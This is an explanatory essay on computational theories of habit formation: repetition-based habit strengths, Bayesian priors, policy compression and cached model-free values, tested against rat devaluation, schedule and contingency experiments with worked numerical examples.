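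A rule for weighting the habit and goal-directed systems can also be derived from probability theory. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes DopAct, a model by Rafal Bogacz that has nearly the same habit update as the model of Miller and colleagues. The goal-directed system predicts the reward for a given intensity of action, and the habit system predicts the intensity itself from past behaviour. The agent then finds the most probable intensity using Bayes' rule, which combines the two predictions according to their reliability.

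Suppose that each unit of pressing yields one unit of food, two units of food are available, and the habit system predicts a pressing intensity of 1. The goal-directed system alone would produce an intensity of 2. If the two systems are equally certain, the agent presses at 1.5. If the variance of the goal-directed prediction is four times that of the habit prediction, the agent presses at 1.2. The model needs no separate arbiter because each system's influence follows from its certainty. DopAct does make its own assumptions, including that both predictions are normally distributed.

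The habit update is also an assumption. It strengthens the habit as much after a weak press as after a vigorous one, whereas Thorndike's law of exercise took vigour and duration into account. DopAct's habit system learns about action intensity, and learns more when the stimulus is stronger.

Finally, the basic model assumes that experience comes in separate trials, with one action in each. This suits a task in which a person picks between two options, but not one in which a rat can press a lever whenever it likes. To simulate such experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced the single action with a rate of pressing. Neither version describes what happens within a trial, so neither can predict how long an agent takes to respond, or how the action prediction error changes between the cue's appearance and the agent's action. Collingwood developed her own models partly to fill these gaps.

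## Why might it pay to repeat past actions regardless of reward?

Several theories derive a tendency to repeat past actions from a purpose, such as choosing consistently or saving memory. Miller and colleagues instead assume that repetition strengthens habits, without deriving this from anything an agent needs. The purpose isn't obvious, because an agent seeking reward seems able to choose its actions from its memory of past rewards, without tracking how often it has taken each one.

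### Past choices as a prior

Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing control*, apply Bayes' rule to the choice between actions, as DopAct does to the intensity of one. They combine a prior, meaning what the agent expects before it weighs the evidence, with a measure of how well each action fits its goal:

P(action) ∝ prior × fit with the goal

The symbol ∝ means that the agent computes the product for every action, then scales the results so they add up to 1. The fit comes from planning, in which the agent predicts each action's reward from what it has learned about payoffs. The prior is the habit. The agent adds one to an action's count each time it takes that action, whether or not a reward follows, and the action's prior is roughly its share of the total count.

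The starting count determines how fast habits form. A few choices change the shares a great deal if every count starts at 1, but hardly at all if every count starts at 100. Schwöbel and colleagues simulated both kinds of agent for 100 trials with two levers, one rewarded 90% of the time and the other 10%. The strong habit learner, which started at 1, chose the better lever 94% of the time. The weak one, which started at 100, did so 80% of the time. The strong learner's counts for the two levers would then be about 95 to 7, giving the better lever a prior of 0.93. The weak learner's would be about 180 to 120, giving it a prior of 0.60.

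If planning now favours the other lever by three to one, the strong habit learner still presses the old lever 82% of the time, because 0.93 × 0.25 is much larger than 0.07 × 0.75. The weak one presses it 33% of the time, and an agent with no habit 25%. Like DopAct, the model has no separate arbiter. The prior determines the choice when planning barely distinguishes the levers, and matters less when planning strongly favours one.

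### Losing a habit by changing context

The agent keeps separate counts for each context, meaning each set of rules about which actions are rewarded. It cannot observe the context directly, so it infers it from its rewards and its own actions. The counts for a new context start at their initial values, and its prior is even. If the strong habit learner above became certain that the context had changed, its chance of pressing the old lever would fall from 82% to 25% on the next trial, without any unlearning. If it were only half sure, the chance would be about 53%. The agent would keep the old counts and could use them again if the old context returned.

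In the simulations, no cue signalled the change, so adapting took longer. Schwöbel and colleagues swapped the levers' payoffs after trial 100. The weak habit learner inferred a new context at trial 103 and changed its behaviour at trial 107, while the strong one inferred it at trial 107 and changed its behaviour at trial 116. The strong learner was slower partly because the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the context, so continuing to press the old lever made the old context seem more likely.

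When the original payoffs returned after another 100 trials, the agents recognised them and recovered their old behaviour within about three trials, whereas agents new to the task had needed about 40. The simulation made this easier by making the agents completely unsure of the context when the payoffs returned, as a mouse might be when an experimenter lifts it out of its home cage. The result fits Bouton's report that a habit of pressing weakens in a different box.

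The simulations suggest that strong habits increase reward between changes and reduce it just after them. In the first 15 trials after the swap, the strong habit learner chose the newly better lever 7% of the time, and the weak habit learner chose it 47% of the time. From trial 116 onwards, the figures were 92% and 78%. But this model has no inverse temperature, so the agent becomes more decisive mainly through a strong prior. An agent with no habits and a high inverse temperature might have done as well between changes and better after them.

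### Paying for information about the situation

A different argument starts from memory. An agent that responds differently in every situation has to store and use a lot of information about situations, whereas one that always does the same thing needs none. Policy compression is the theory that agents give up some reward to keep this information low. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure the information by the policy's complexity, which is the average over situations and choices of

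log [π(a|s) / P(a)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and P(a) is how often the agent takes a across all situations. The complexity is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every situation. *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set size effects* (2024) justifies the measure with Claude Shannon's theorem that this average is also the smallest number of bits needed to transmit the information without error.

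Suppose that each unit of complexity costs the agent 1/β units of reward. In each situation it then wants to maximise

Σ π(a|s) × ( Q(s,a) − (1/β) × log [π(a|s) / P(a)] )

where Q(s,a) is the expected reward. At the best policy, the agent cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so the marginal gain must be the same for every action it uses:

Q(s,a) − (1/β) × (log π(a|s) − log P(a) + 1) = constant

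(Shifting probability also changes P(a), but the effects cancel because the frequencies must still add up to 1.) Rearranging gives

π(a|s) ∝ exp( β × Q(s,a) + log P(a) )

This is the softmax rule with one extra term, the logarithm of the action's overall frequency. Frequent actions get a bonus in every situation, including those where they bring no reward.

Lai and Gershman illustrate this with three situations and three actions. Action A is rewarded in two situations, B in the third, and C in none. If the situations are equally likely and the reward is 1, solving the equations gives the following choices in the third situation, where A earns no reward.

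| β | Chance of A in the third situation, policy compression | Same chance, ordinary softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 27% |
| 1 | 69% | 21% |
| 2 | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% |

The ordinary softmax agent makes the two mistakes, A and C, equally often. The compressing agent never chooses C, and all its mistakes repeat what it does in other situations. When information is penalised heavily enough (β below about 0.69), it ignores the situation altogether.

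The theory also predicts how long choices take. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice, defines the complexity of a single choice as log [π(a|s) / P(a)]. In the example with β at 2, this is 0.28 for choosing A where it is rewarded and 0.97 for choosing B where it is rewarded. Lai and Gershman expect more complex choices to be slower, so the common action should also be quicker.

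In a test of the theory, 200 people learned online which of three keys earned a point for each of several pictures. They favoured the keys they pressed most often overall, and more strongly when they had less time. Models without a penalty for complexity could not reproduce this, but a model that simply tracked past key presses might have done as well as one with the penalty.

An agent that only faces one lever box has no situations to tell apart, so its policy complexity is zero whatever it does, and its best policy is to take the best action every time. Policy compression therefore explains why an action spreads from one situation to another, but it explains persistence in the same box only if the agent's estimate of how often it takes each action is out of date.

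*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such an estimate, which is in effect a repetition learner that keeps one record for all situations. If the agent has chosen A 98% of the time and B becomes worth 0.5 more than A, then with β at 5 it still chooses A on 80% of trials at first.

### Habits as saved deliberation

The counts in Schwöbel and colleagues' model rise regardless of reward, but they still reflect it indirectly, because planning helped to pick the actions that the agent counted. A habit can therefore preserve the results of earlier planning, which is useful if planning is noisy. Suppose planning finds the better lever 75% of the time, with independent errors on each occasion. The majority of three such choices is right 84% of the time.

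Past choices help only if the errors are new on each trial. If the agent plans each time from the same memory of rewards, and that memory favours one lever by three to one, its past choices add no information. But once the counts of those choices also reach three to one, multiplying them by the fit gives nine to one, so the agent becomes more confident without having learned anything. The prior also doesn't save any effort in this model, because the agent still plans on every trial.

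Schwöbel and colleagues cite 2016 work by Karl Friston and colleagues as an earlier treatment of habits as priors. That work is part of active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it prefers and acts to reduce the gap between prediction and result.

Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, draw on the same theory but relate the two kinds of behaviour differently. Their simulated robot acts on an internal variable that they call its intention. In habitual behaviour it draws the intention from a fixed prior that contains no goal, and in goal-directed behaviour from a distribution that takes the goal into account. It finds the second distribution by minimising a quantity called free energy:

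free energy = prediction error + divergence of the goal-directed intention from the habitual one

Suppose the intention is a single number and both distributions are bell curves with a variance of 1. The divergence is then m²/2, where m is the distance between their centres. If the goal alone would be best met at m = 2, and the prediction error is (2 − m)²/2, the divergence and error add up to 2 when the robot follows only habit (m = 0) or only the goal (m = 2). The sum falls to 1 at m = 1, halfway between them.

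The robot's habits do depend on reward, however. Han and colleagues first train them with a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward, and only then have the robot plan towards goals using the movements it has learned. Their account explains how planning can benefit from habits and why it should not stray far from them without good reason, but it doesn't explain why an action should become habitual through repetition alone.

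### When does repetition earn more reward?

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, asked whether a tendency to repeat improves performance even if information costs nothing. Choice hysteresis is the tendency to repeat past choices more often than their outcomes justify. The study compared two sources of it. Gradual perseveration adds a decaying record of past choices, C, to the softmax:

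P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp( −β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(C_A − C_B) ))

A positive φ makes the agent repeat its past actions, and a negative φ makes it alternate. The other source of repetition is positivity bias, which means learning faster from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. This bias leads to repetition only of actions that have sometimes been rewarded.

A small example shows how perseveration can help or hurt. Rewards are 1 or −1, and an agent has correctly learned that A is worth 0.5 and B is worth −0.5. Two unlucky losses at a learning rate of 0.3 lower A's value to about −0.27. With β at 5, the agent would now choose A 76% of the time from values alone. If φ is 2 and its choice record favours A by 0.8, it chooses A, which is still the better option, 94% of the time. But if the payoffs have reversed and the values favour B by the same margin, the record raises the chance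 of wrongly choosing A from 24% to 60%.

Hoxha and colleagues used simulated evolution to set the parameters. In each generation, 1,000 agents played 160 trials, the least accurate 5% left no descendants, and the most accurate 5% left two each. After 200 generations they checked whether the average φ was positive, and they repeated each simulation 100 times.

| Environment | Simulations that ended with a tendency to repeat |
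|---|---|
| Stable, options pay 95% and 5% | 84% |
| Stable, options pay 75% and 25% | 52% |
| Stable, options pay 55% and 45% | 0% |
| Stable, options pay 95% and 45% | 80% |
| Stable, two long periods of 80 trials | 100% |
| Any of nine environments with reversals | 0% |

Repetition evolved reliably only where the agent could find the better option and then had time to benefit from it. A second batch of simulations of the 75% and 25% environment gave 36% instead of 52%, so selection there was weak. Wherever rewards reversed, even once in 160 trials, the agents evolved to alternate. Positivity bias evolved more reliably, appearing in every simulation of every stable environment except the 95% and 45% one, and in most simulations with few reversals. In populations that started with a positivity bias, repetition never evolved, which suggests that it had little to add.

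These simulations scored agents only on accuracy and did not penalize memory use, so they do not test the policy compression claim that repetition saves memory. They also gave the agents no separate contexts, so an agent could not drop one habit and recover another, as it can in Schwöbel and colleagues' model.

### How far reward can override repetition

Under both the count-based prior and policy compression, reward always affects behaviour. When two actions are equally rewarded, an agent using either rule alone takes each about as often as it has in the past, so an existing preference persists but does not tend to grow. If one action then brings more reward, the agent takes it more often, and repetition can only slow this change. In the model of Miller and colleagues, by contrast, a strong enough habit can sustain itself indefinitely against a better alternative.

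A habit that only slows a change in behaviour can still look like one that ignores reward. The counts of past actions never decay, so they weigh more the longer training lasts. After 1,000 or more training trials, Schwöbel and colleagues' strong habit learner failed to switch levers within the 100 trials after the swap.

Raising the stakes also distinguishes the theories. If each unit of information carries a fixed penalty, multiplying every reward by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four. In the three-situation example, this cuts the useless repetition of A from 69% to 4%. If the agent instead has a fixed capacity that it always uses in full, larger rewards change nothing, because the same policy still gives the most reward. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a penalty rising with the square of complexity fitted people's choices best. This favours a penalty over a fixed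 capacity, and so supports the view that repetition shrinks when more is at stake.

Devaluation is a harder test for the count-based prior, because planning immediately accounts for an outcome becoming worthless. When Schwöbel and colleagues devalued the old lever's reward and swapped the payoffs at the same time, agents trained for 100 trials kept choosing the old lever for at most about four trials. After 500 or more training trials, the strongest habit learners kept choosing it for up to eight.

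## Can repetition explain why overtrained animals keep working for an outcome they no longer want?

Any theory of habits has to reproduce a result that Adams published in 1982. According to Smith and Graybiel, after Adams paired the food with illness, rats that had trained only until they mastered the task pressed the lever less, while rats that had trained far beyond that point kept pressing.

### What 100 and 500 presses do to a habit

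Suppose one simulated rat presses a lever 100 times and another presses it 500 times, and every press earns a pellet. With a habit learning rate of 0.01, the habit strength of pressing after N presses is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 0.63 for the lightly trained rat and 0.99 for the overtrained one. The alternative, doing something else, earns nothing and has a habit strength of 0. A pellet is worth 1 during training and −1 after the illness.

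The table uses the drive and arbitration equations of Miller and colleagues' 2019 model, as Collingwood gives them, with the same constants as earlier (β_H = β_Q = w_g = w_h = 5 and w_0 = 0).

| | After 100 presses | After 500 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Habit strength of pressing | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Weight on habit at the end of training | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Chance of pressing at the end of training | 97% | 99% |
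| Chance of pressing at the first opportunity in the test | 83% | 99% |
| Chance of pressing a few opportunities later | about 30% | 99% |

Both rats know that the pellet is now bad, and the goal-directed system in each opposes pressing. The lightly trained rat hesitates, because its habit is just weak enough for this opposition to affect its choices. It then takes each option some of the time, which raises g, the measure of how much the choice matters. As g rises, the weight on habit falls to about 0.5, and the rat presses even less. The overtrained rat never hesitates, so its g stays small and habit keeps controlling its behaviour.

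This makes the change from action to habit abrupt. With the same constants, a rat that had pressed 150 times before the test would press half the time during it, and a rat that had pressed 190 times would press 96% of the time.

This result depends heavily on the constants, though. If the fixed bias w_0 is −2 instead of 0, the rat with 500 presses also drops to roughly 20%, and more practice would not help it form a habit, because habit strength cannot exceed 1. The model can therefore produce either Adams's overtrained rats or rats that never form a habit, depending on constants that no one has measured independently. Models without any repetition learner, including the one in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, also reproduce the overtraining effect.

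### Free pellets

Miller and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Hammond on contingency degradation. They report that their model also reproduces the habitual animal's indifference to such degradation.

Free pellets don't change the overtrained rat's habit strength, so the model easily explains why it keeps pressing. The model has more trouble with the lightly trained rat, which should press less. If pellets arrive just as often without pressing, both options are worth 1 and g falls to zero. Under the arbitration rule, this loss of contingency raises the weight on habit to 0.90, and the rat with only 100 presses goes on pressing 95% of the time. Adding a penalty for each press would help, but with these constants the penalty would have to be about 0.8 of a pellet to bring this rat down to 50%.

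The problem disappears if the experimenter withholds pellets whenever the rat presses. Not pressing is then worth 1 more than pressing, as it was after the illness, and the results match the table. Miller and colleagues' simulations, which use a rate of pressing, may not have this problem.

### Why schedules matter

Dickinson and colleagues found in 1983 that interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules. Repetition alone cannot explain this difference. If it could, rats that had pressed equally often would have equally strong habits, whatever the schedule. If anything, ratio schedules would produce stronger habits, because they reward speed and so give rats a reason to press more.

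The schedule effect has to come from the model's arbiter. In the opening section's example, doubling the rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute earns one extra pellet a minute on the ratio schedule and about 0.02 on the interval schedule. Suppose a rat on each schedule presses at the faster rate 80% of the time, and its habit strengths match. The two rats have identical habits, but habit has more control on the interval schedule, where g is about 0.01 and the weight on habit is 0.89, than on the ratio schedule, where g is 0.4 and the weight is 0.53.

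This is hardly a prediction, because the schedule effect had been known for 36 years when the model appeared, and g is close to being Dickinson's own explanation written into the arbitration rule. The rule can still be tested, however, because it implies that schedules matter through how pressing faster or slower changes the reward. DeRusso and colleagues, whose work Collingwood summarises, found evidence against this. They compared fixed intervals, where the wait for the next pellet is always the same, with variable ones, and held the correlation between pressing and reward constant. Variable intervals still produced more habitual behaviour. DeRusso and colleagues attributed this to the animal's uncertainty about when a press would be rewarded, and Garr and colleagues later obtained the same pattern.

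A defender of repetition could reply that animals respond steadily on variable intervals, whereas on fixed intervals they stop after each reward and speed up as the next one comes due. Steady pressing throughout the session might build a stronger habit of pressing in that box, but this argument works only if the rats on variable intervals spent more of their time pressing.

### Habits from a lost correlation

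Perez and Dickinson's theory, published in 2020, also has two systems, but both learn from reward and they work without an arbiter. The goal-directed system's strength depends on the correlation the animal experiences between its rate of pressing and the rate of pellets. The habit system's strength depends on how likely a pellet is to come soon after a press. The animal's tendency to press is the sum of the two strengths.

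Overtraining matters in this theory because practised animals press at a steady pace. On the interval schedule above, a new rat whose pressing varies between 2 and 20 presses a minute would earn between 0.67 and 0.95 pellets a minute, a difference it could notice. A practised rat that stays between 35 and 45 presses a minute would earn between 0.972 and 0.978, and chance variation in the pellets would hide the difference. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in 20, the same practised rat would earn between 1.75 and 2.25 pellets a minute, so it would still experience a correlation between pressing and pellets as long as its rate varied at all.

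Repetition produces habits in both theories, but for different reasons. In Miller and colleagues' model, each press strengthens the habit. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, practice removes the variation in pressing rate from which the animal learned what pressing does, while the pellets keep strengthening the habit.

### Overtrained animals that still care about the outcome

Long training often fails to produce a habit. Eder and Dignath describe a study in which Colwill and Rescorla trained rats extensively on two actions, each of which earned a different food. After the experimenters paired one food with illness, the rats worked less for that food but not for the other. The rats often did not stop working for the devalued food entirely, and some researchers took the remaining responses as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath give two other explanations. The animal may have been checking whether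 the action still produced nothing, and the devaluation was usually incomplete. In people, too, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* found no effect of extensive training on sensitivity to devaluation.

Both theories can accommodate the two-food result. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, an animal with two levers keeps switching between them, so its rate of pressing each lever alternates between zero and high. Each lever's pellet rate rises and falls with the pressing, so the correlation between the two never fades.

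In the repetition model, two equally practised actions have equal habit strengths, which cancel out when the rat chooses between them. If one food were worth 1 and the other −1, the rat would choose the good food 73% of the time even if habit had 90% of the control, and the model's arbitration rule would give habit less than 1% of the control. So a choice between two well-practised levers is a poor test for habits, because any remaining goal-directed influence will determine which one the rat prefers.

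That reply applies only when both options are available to the animal at once. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* used a multiple schedule, in which periods with different rewards alternate. A pellet became available every 15 seconds on average in one kind of period and every 90 seconds in the other. Rats remained goal-directed after earning 470 or more pellets on the leaner schedule. In a later experiment with fewer pellets, rats pressed more for the devalued food on the richer schedule than on the leaner one. A simple count of presses would predict the opposite, because earning a given number of pellets takes a sixth of the time on the richer schedule, so the rats had probably pressed less there in training.

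Experiments by Thrailkill and colleagues pose more problems for the repetition model. In 2018 they rewarded rats for pressing only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the experimenters devalued the food. By contrast, habits can appear after about 360 rewarded presses when rats can press freely throughout a session. With the tone, rats formed a habit when they could earn at least one pellet every time it played, but not when only half of the tones brought a pellet, even though the experimenters matched the number of pellets.

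A follow-up study in 2021 used 6-second tones and matched the number of rewarded tones, so the rats that got a pellet in only half of the tones heard about twice as many. These rats had more opportunities to press but stayed goal-directed, while the rats that always got a pellet formed a habit. The repetition model predicts that habit should be at least as strong in the rats that heard more tones. The arbiter adds to this wrong prediction, because pressing in a tone that is rewarded half the time is worth half as much, which makes g smaller and the weight on habit larger.

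These results fit Bouton's view that habits depend on how predictable the reward is, but that view also has an exception. When the cue was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not every trial ended in a reward, perhaps because that cue is more noticeable than a tone.

### Getting goal-directed control back

Habits in rats are also easier to undo than the usual account of overtraining suggests. Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a little lever training in one box and much more in another, then devalued the food in both. The rats pressed out of habit in the box with more training, but in the first box they pressed less for the devalued food. They were also goal-directed in a third box, where they had never pressed a lever.

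The repetition model can explain why goal-directed control returns in a new box, because it stores a separate habit strength for each situation. In the new box the habit strength of pressing is 0, so the goal-directed system decides. This explanation also assumes that the rat's knowledge of what pressing produces carries over from box to box while its habits do not. The result is hard to explain with Perez and Dickinson's theory, in which an action that becomes habitual loses its goal-directed strength, so there should be none left to recover in the other box.

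Small surprises have the same effect as a new box. In experiments published in 2020, Bouton and colleagues trained rats until pressing was habitual and then, for a single session, replaced the usual grain pellets with sugar or the usual sugar with grain. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Feeding another group an unrelated food in their home cage for half an hour before the test had the same effect.

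Such a meal would change nothing in Miller and colleagues' model, neither the habit strengths nor the values of pressing and not pressing. Schwöbel and colleagues' model might do better, since its agent infers the context from experience and gives a new context an even prior. If a surprising pellet makes the rat suspect that the rules have changed, its habit should lose influence at once. It is less clear how a meal in the home cage would suggest new rules in the lever box.

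Brain studies also indicate that overtrained animals keep their knowledge of outcomes. Smith and Graybiel report that damaging or inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement, makes habitual behaviour sensitive to outcomes again. In 2018 Shipman and colleagues trained rats extensively on one action in one box and moderately on another action in a second box. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex, a part of the frontal lobe, reduced only the extensively trained action, while inactivating the nearby prelimbic cortex reduced only the moderately trained action. Yet devaluation showed that the rats were performing both actions for their outcomes.

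Long practice had therefore changed how the brain produced an action that still passed the test for goal-directed control. This result fits the repetition model, in which an action can have high habit strength while the arbiter gives habit little weight. It also suggests that the devaluation test measures the balance between goal-directed and habitual control, and is a poor measure of habit strength.

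### One system instead of two

Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, do without both habit strengths and an arbiter. Their simulated rat acts once a second. It plans a few steps ahead using what it has learned about the consequences of each action, and covers everything beyond that with a stored estimate of long-run reward. The value of an action is

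Q = r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.9² r₂ + 0.9³ V

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the planned steps and V is the stored estimate for the state that the plan ends in. Three steps are just enough to go to the lever, go to the food tray and eat. The pellet at the end of that plan counts for 0.81 of its worth, and whatever V holds counts for 0.73.

Okitsu and Sakai trained the simulated rat for between 1 and 40 sessions of 30 minutes. A pellet became available every 30 seconds on average, allowing about 60 per session. They then changed the pellet's worth from 1 to −1 and gave a five-minute test without pellets. The more sessions the rat had trained for, the less its pressing dropped. To check whether learning during the test caused this pattern, they also froze all learning after training and compared rats with and without a devalued pellet. The drop again shrank with training.

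The rat learns what each step leads to within relatively few sessions, but V, its stored prediction of reward, takes much longer to learn because it has to reach far into the future. Early in training, the rat's behaviour depends mostly on planning, so it adjusts as soon as the pellet becomes bad. Later, V contributes more and still reflects the pellet's earlier value, so overtraining produces persistence without any repetition learner.

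The model does not predict how long this takes, because Okitsu and Sakai chose the learning rates so that learning would be visible over the planned number of sessions. After 25 sessions, or about 1,500 pellets, devaluation still clearly reduced simulated pressing, whereas real rats can form habits after a few hundred pellets. Okitsu and Sakai also acknowledge that the depth of planning affects the balance between planning and stored value. Only one of the two levers delivered food in their simulations of overtraining, so it is unclear whether the model would stay sensitive to devaluation after long training with two foods.

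### Where the theories part

In most overtraining experiments, animals that press more also earn more pellets, spend longer in the box and settle into a steadier pace. The theories' predictions would differ in an experiment that varied the number of presses but not the number of pellets. Two groups of rats could each earn 100 pellets over the same period, one group pressing once per pellet and the other a random number of times averaging five. The experimenters would then devalue the pellet for half of each group and test all the rats in the same box.

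With a learning rate of 0.01, the repetition model gives the one-press group a habit strength of 0.63 and the five-press group 0.99. As in the table, devaluation should sharply reduce pressing in the one-press group and hardly affect the five-press group. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, both groups can experience a correlation between pressing and pellets because both are on ratio schedules. But the five-press group should form the weaker habit, because a pellet follows only a fifth of its presses, compared with every press in the one-press group. Okitsu and Sakai's model should show little difference, because the two groups earn the same number of pellets at the same rate.

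The most likely complication is that rats might learn to produce a burst of presses as a single action. The five-press group would then have repeated that action only about 100 times. The random number of presses is meant to prevent this, and recordings of the pauses between presses would show whether it worked.

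## Are habits stored reward values, as model-free reinforcement learning says?

Many modellers explain persistence after devaluation by treating habits as stored model-free values, with no repetition learner. These values record how much reward an action earned but not which reward. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, gave this theory its standard form. They call the stored number a cached value and contrast it with tree search, a model-based method that looks several steps ahead, as a chess player does. Looking up a cached value takes almost no effort, whereas tree search takes time and memory but can use everything the agent currently knows.

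In this theory, both systems pursue reward, and a habit approximates planning with less computation. The theory does not claim that caching explains all behaviour. Daw, Niv and Dayan describe model-free theories as "an incomplete picture of action control in the brain" in a second 2005 paper, *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*.

### A cached value before and after devaluation

Daw and colleagues reduce the rat's task to two steps. The rat presses a lever, which drops a pellet into a tray, and then enters the tray to get it. Because the rat gets the pellet only after the second step, a model-free learner updates the stored value of pressing towards the stored value of entering the tray. If a pellet is worth 1, both stored values end up close to 1 after long training.

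The experimenter now makes the pellets worthless, away from the lever. A rat that plans works out that pressing puts a pellet in the tray, that entering the tray gets the pellet, and that the pellet is worth 0, so it immediately values pressing at 0. A rat that relies on cached values still values each step at 1, because it has taken neither step since the pellets changed. In the usual test without pellets, its value for pressing falls to 0.9 after one press and 0.81 after two. The value falls in the same way for a rat whose pellets are still good, so the experimenter finds no difference between the two rats and concludes that they have a habit.

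Suppose instead that the lever keeps delivering the worthless pellets. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a softmax with an inverse temperature of 5. The rat's only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0.

| Worthless pellets collected | Cached value of entering the tray | Cached value of pressing | Chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 99% |
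| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 88% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 71% |

The value of entering the tray falls first, and then the value of pressing falls. A rat that planned would press 50% of the time from the start, because both of its options are worth 0.

Real animals probably stop pressing faster than this, since overtraining hardly delays stopping when the press still delivers the spoiled food. The theory can partly account for this, because eating the spoiled food also makes the planning system more certain of the food's value, which can return control to planning.

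The repetition model has more difficulty with this result. The overtrained rat simulated in the previous section already knew that the pellet was bad, but pressed anyway because habit mostly controlled its behaviour. Delivering the bad pellet gives that rat no new information, and each further press strengthens the habit. Changing the model's constants so that the rat stops would also make it less likely to keep pressing in the test without pellets. A defender could say that the return of the pellets changes the situation and so weakens the habit, but Miller and colleagues' model does not include this.

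### Why control passes to the cache

In this theory, whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value controls that action. The uncertainty is about the average reward, so a rat can know the value of pressing a lever precisely even if presses are rewarded at random half the time.

Early in training, planning gives more certain estimates because it uses experience efficiently. One worthless pellet immediately changes the planned value of every action that leads to it, whereas cached values change one step at a time, working back from the pellet. With practice both systems become more certain, but neither becomes completely so, because the rat assumes that the world may change and discounts old experience. Even after practice, each step of a planning search adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds none.

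The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how these assumptions work together. Suppose each step of search adds 0.002 to the variance of planning's estimate, and it takes one step to evaluate entering the tray and two to evaluate pressing.

| Action and training | Planning's variance | Cache's variance | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing, early in training | 0.020 + 0.004 = 0.024 | 0.050 | Planning |
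| Pressing, after long training | 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.006 | 0.005 | Cache |
| Entering the tray, after long training | 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004 | 0.005 | Planning |
| Pressing, after long training with two levers and two foods | 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008 | 0.010 | Planning |

In the last row, the rat has divided its experience between two actions, which doubles the variance from limited experience in both systems. This affects the cache more because it uses experience less efficiently.

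Simulations by Daw and colleagues produced the same pattern, which matches the results of overtraining rats with one food and with two. Entering the tray also stays sensitive to devaluation in real rats, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

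The theory explains several results with one rule, but the size of the search error is a free parameter, like the constants in the repetition model. With a smaller error, the simulated rat would never form a habit.

### Does a habit rank actions by reward?

Miller and colleagues place model-free learning on the goal-directed side. They object that a cached value is still a forecast of reward. An agent that relies on cached values compares its options and tends to take the one that has been most rewarding.

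The two views partly disagree about what to call a habit, but they also predict different behaviour. If an animal has pulled a chain many times for little food and pressed a lever a few times for a lot, it should favour the lever if cached values drive its behaviour and the chain if habit strengths do. The rats pressed more for a devalued food after training on the richer of two schedules, even though they had probably pressed less in training, which is closer to the cached-value prediction.

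Contingency degradation, in which pellets come whether or not the rat presses, also separates the views, because the food keeps arriving and cached values can keep changing. The value of not pressing rises towards 1 while the value of pressing stays at 1, so a rat guided by cached values should end up pressing half the time, or less if pressing is tiring. A strong enough repetition habit would keep it pressing nearly always. If the rat chooses by the softmax above, the difference would be slow to appear, because it declines to press on fewer than one opportunity in a hundred and would take about 150 opportunities on average to discover that pellets arrive anyway. Real rats pause much more often than that and should learn sooner. If the rat never cut back its pressing, that would count against cached values, but a slow adjustment would fit either view.

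### Do people who learn from reward form more habits?

If habits are cached values, people who rely more on model-free learning might be expected to persist more after devaluation. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tested this prediction with 90 people recruited online.

On each trial a participant paid one cent to choose between two abstract pictures. Each picture led to one of two coin boxes 70% of the time and to the other box 30% of the time, and each box paid a 25-cent coin with a probability that drifted between 25% and 75%. Choices made after the rare transitions show how a person learns. Suppose someone chooses picture A, a rare transition takes them to the box that usually follows picture B, and the box pays. A model-free learner credits picture A, because choosing it led to a coin. A model-based learner tends to switch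 to B, because B is more likely to lead to that box.

Participants played two such games for 200 trials, one for gold coins and one for silver. They then learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing. In 20 test trials, ten in each game, the results of their choices were hidden. Each choice in the devalued game wasted a cent. On average, people made 3.4 more choices in the game that still paid. This difference was 1.26 choices larger for people whose model-based learning was one standard deviation above average. The same advantage in model-free learning went with an increase of only 0.18, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

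The participants might have worked out from the instructions that the gold game was now pointless, without using what they had learned about the pictures. A second experiment, with 95 new people, therefore used a single game in which one coin box held gold and the other silver. For the last 50 trials of training, the box with the coin that would later lose its value paid 90% of the time, so people came to prefer the picture leading to it. Again, model-based learning predicted who switched after devaluation and model-free learning did not.

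This undermines the simple claim that strong model-free learners have strong habits, but it does not rule out cached values. A person whose planning is weak has to fall back on something, which could be cached values. The model-free measure also reflects how much a coin on one trial affected the next choice, which is closer to how fast a person learns from reward than to how much control their cached values have. And 200 trials is too few to count as overtraining by the standard of the rat experiments.

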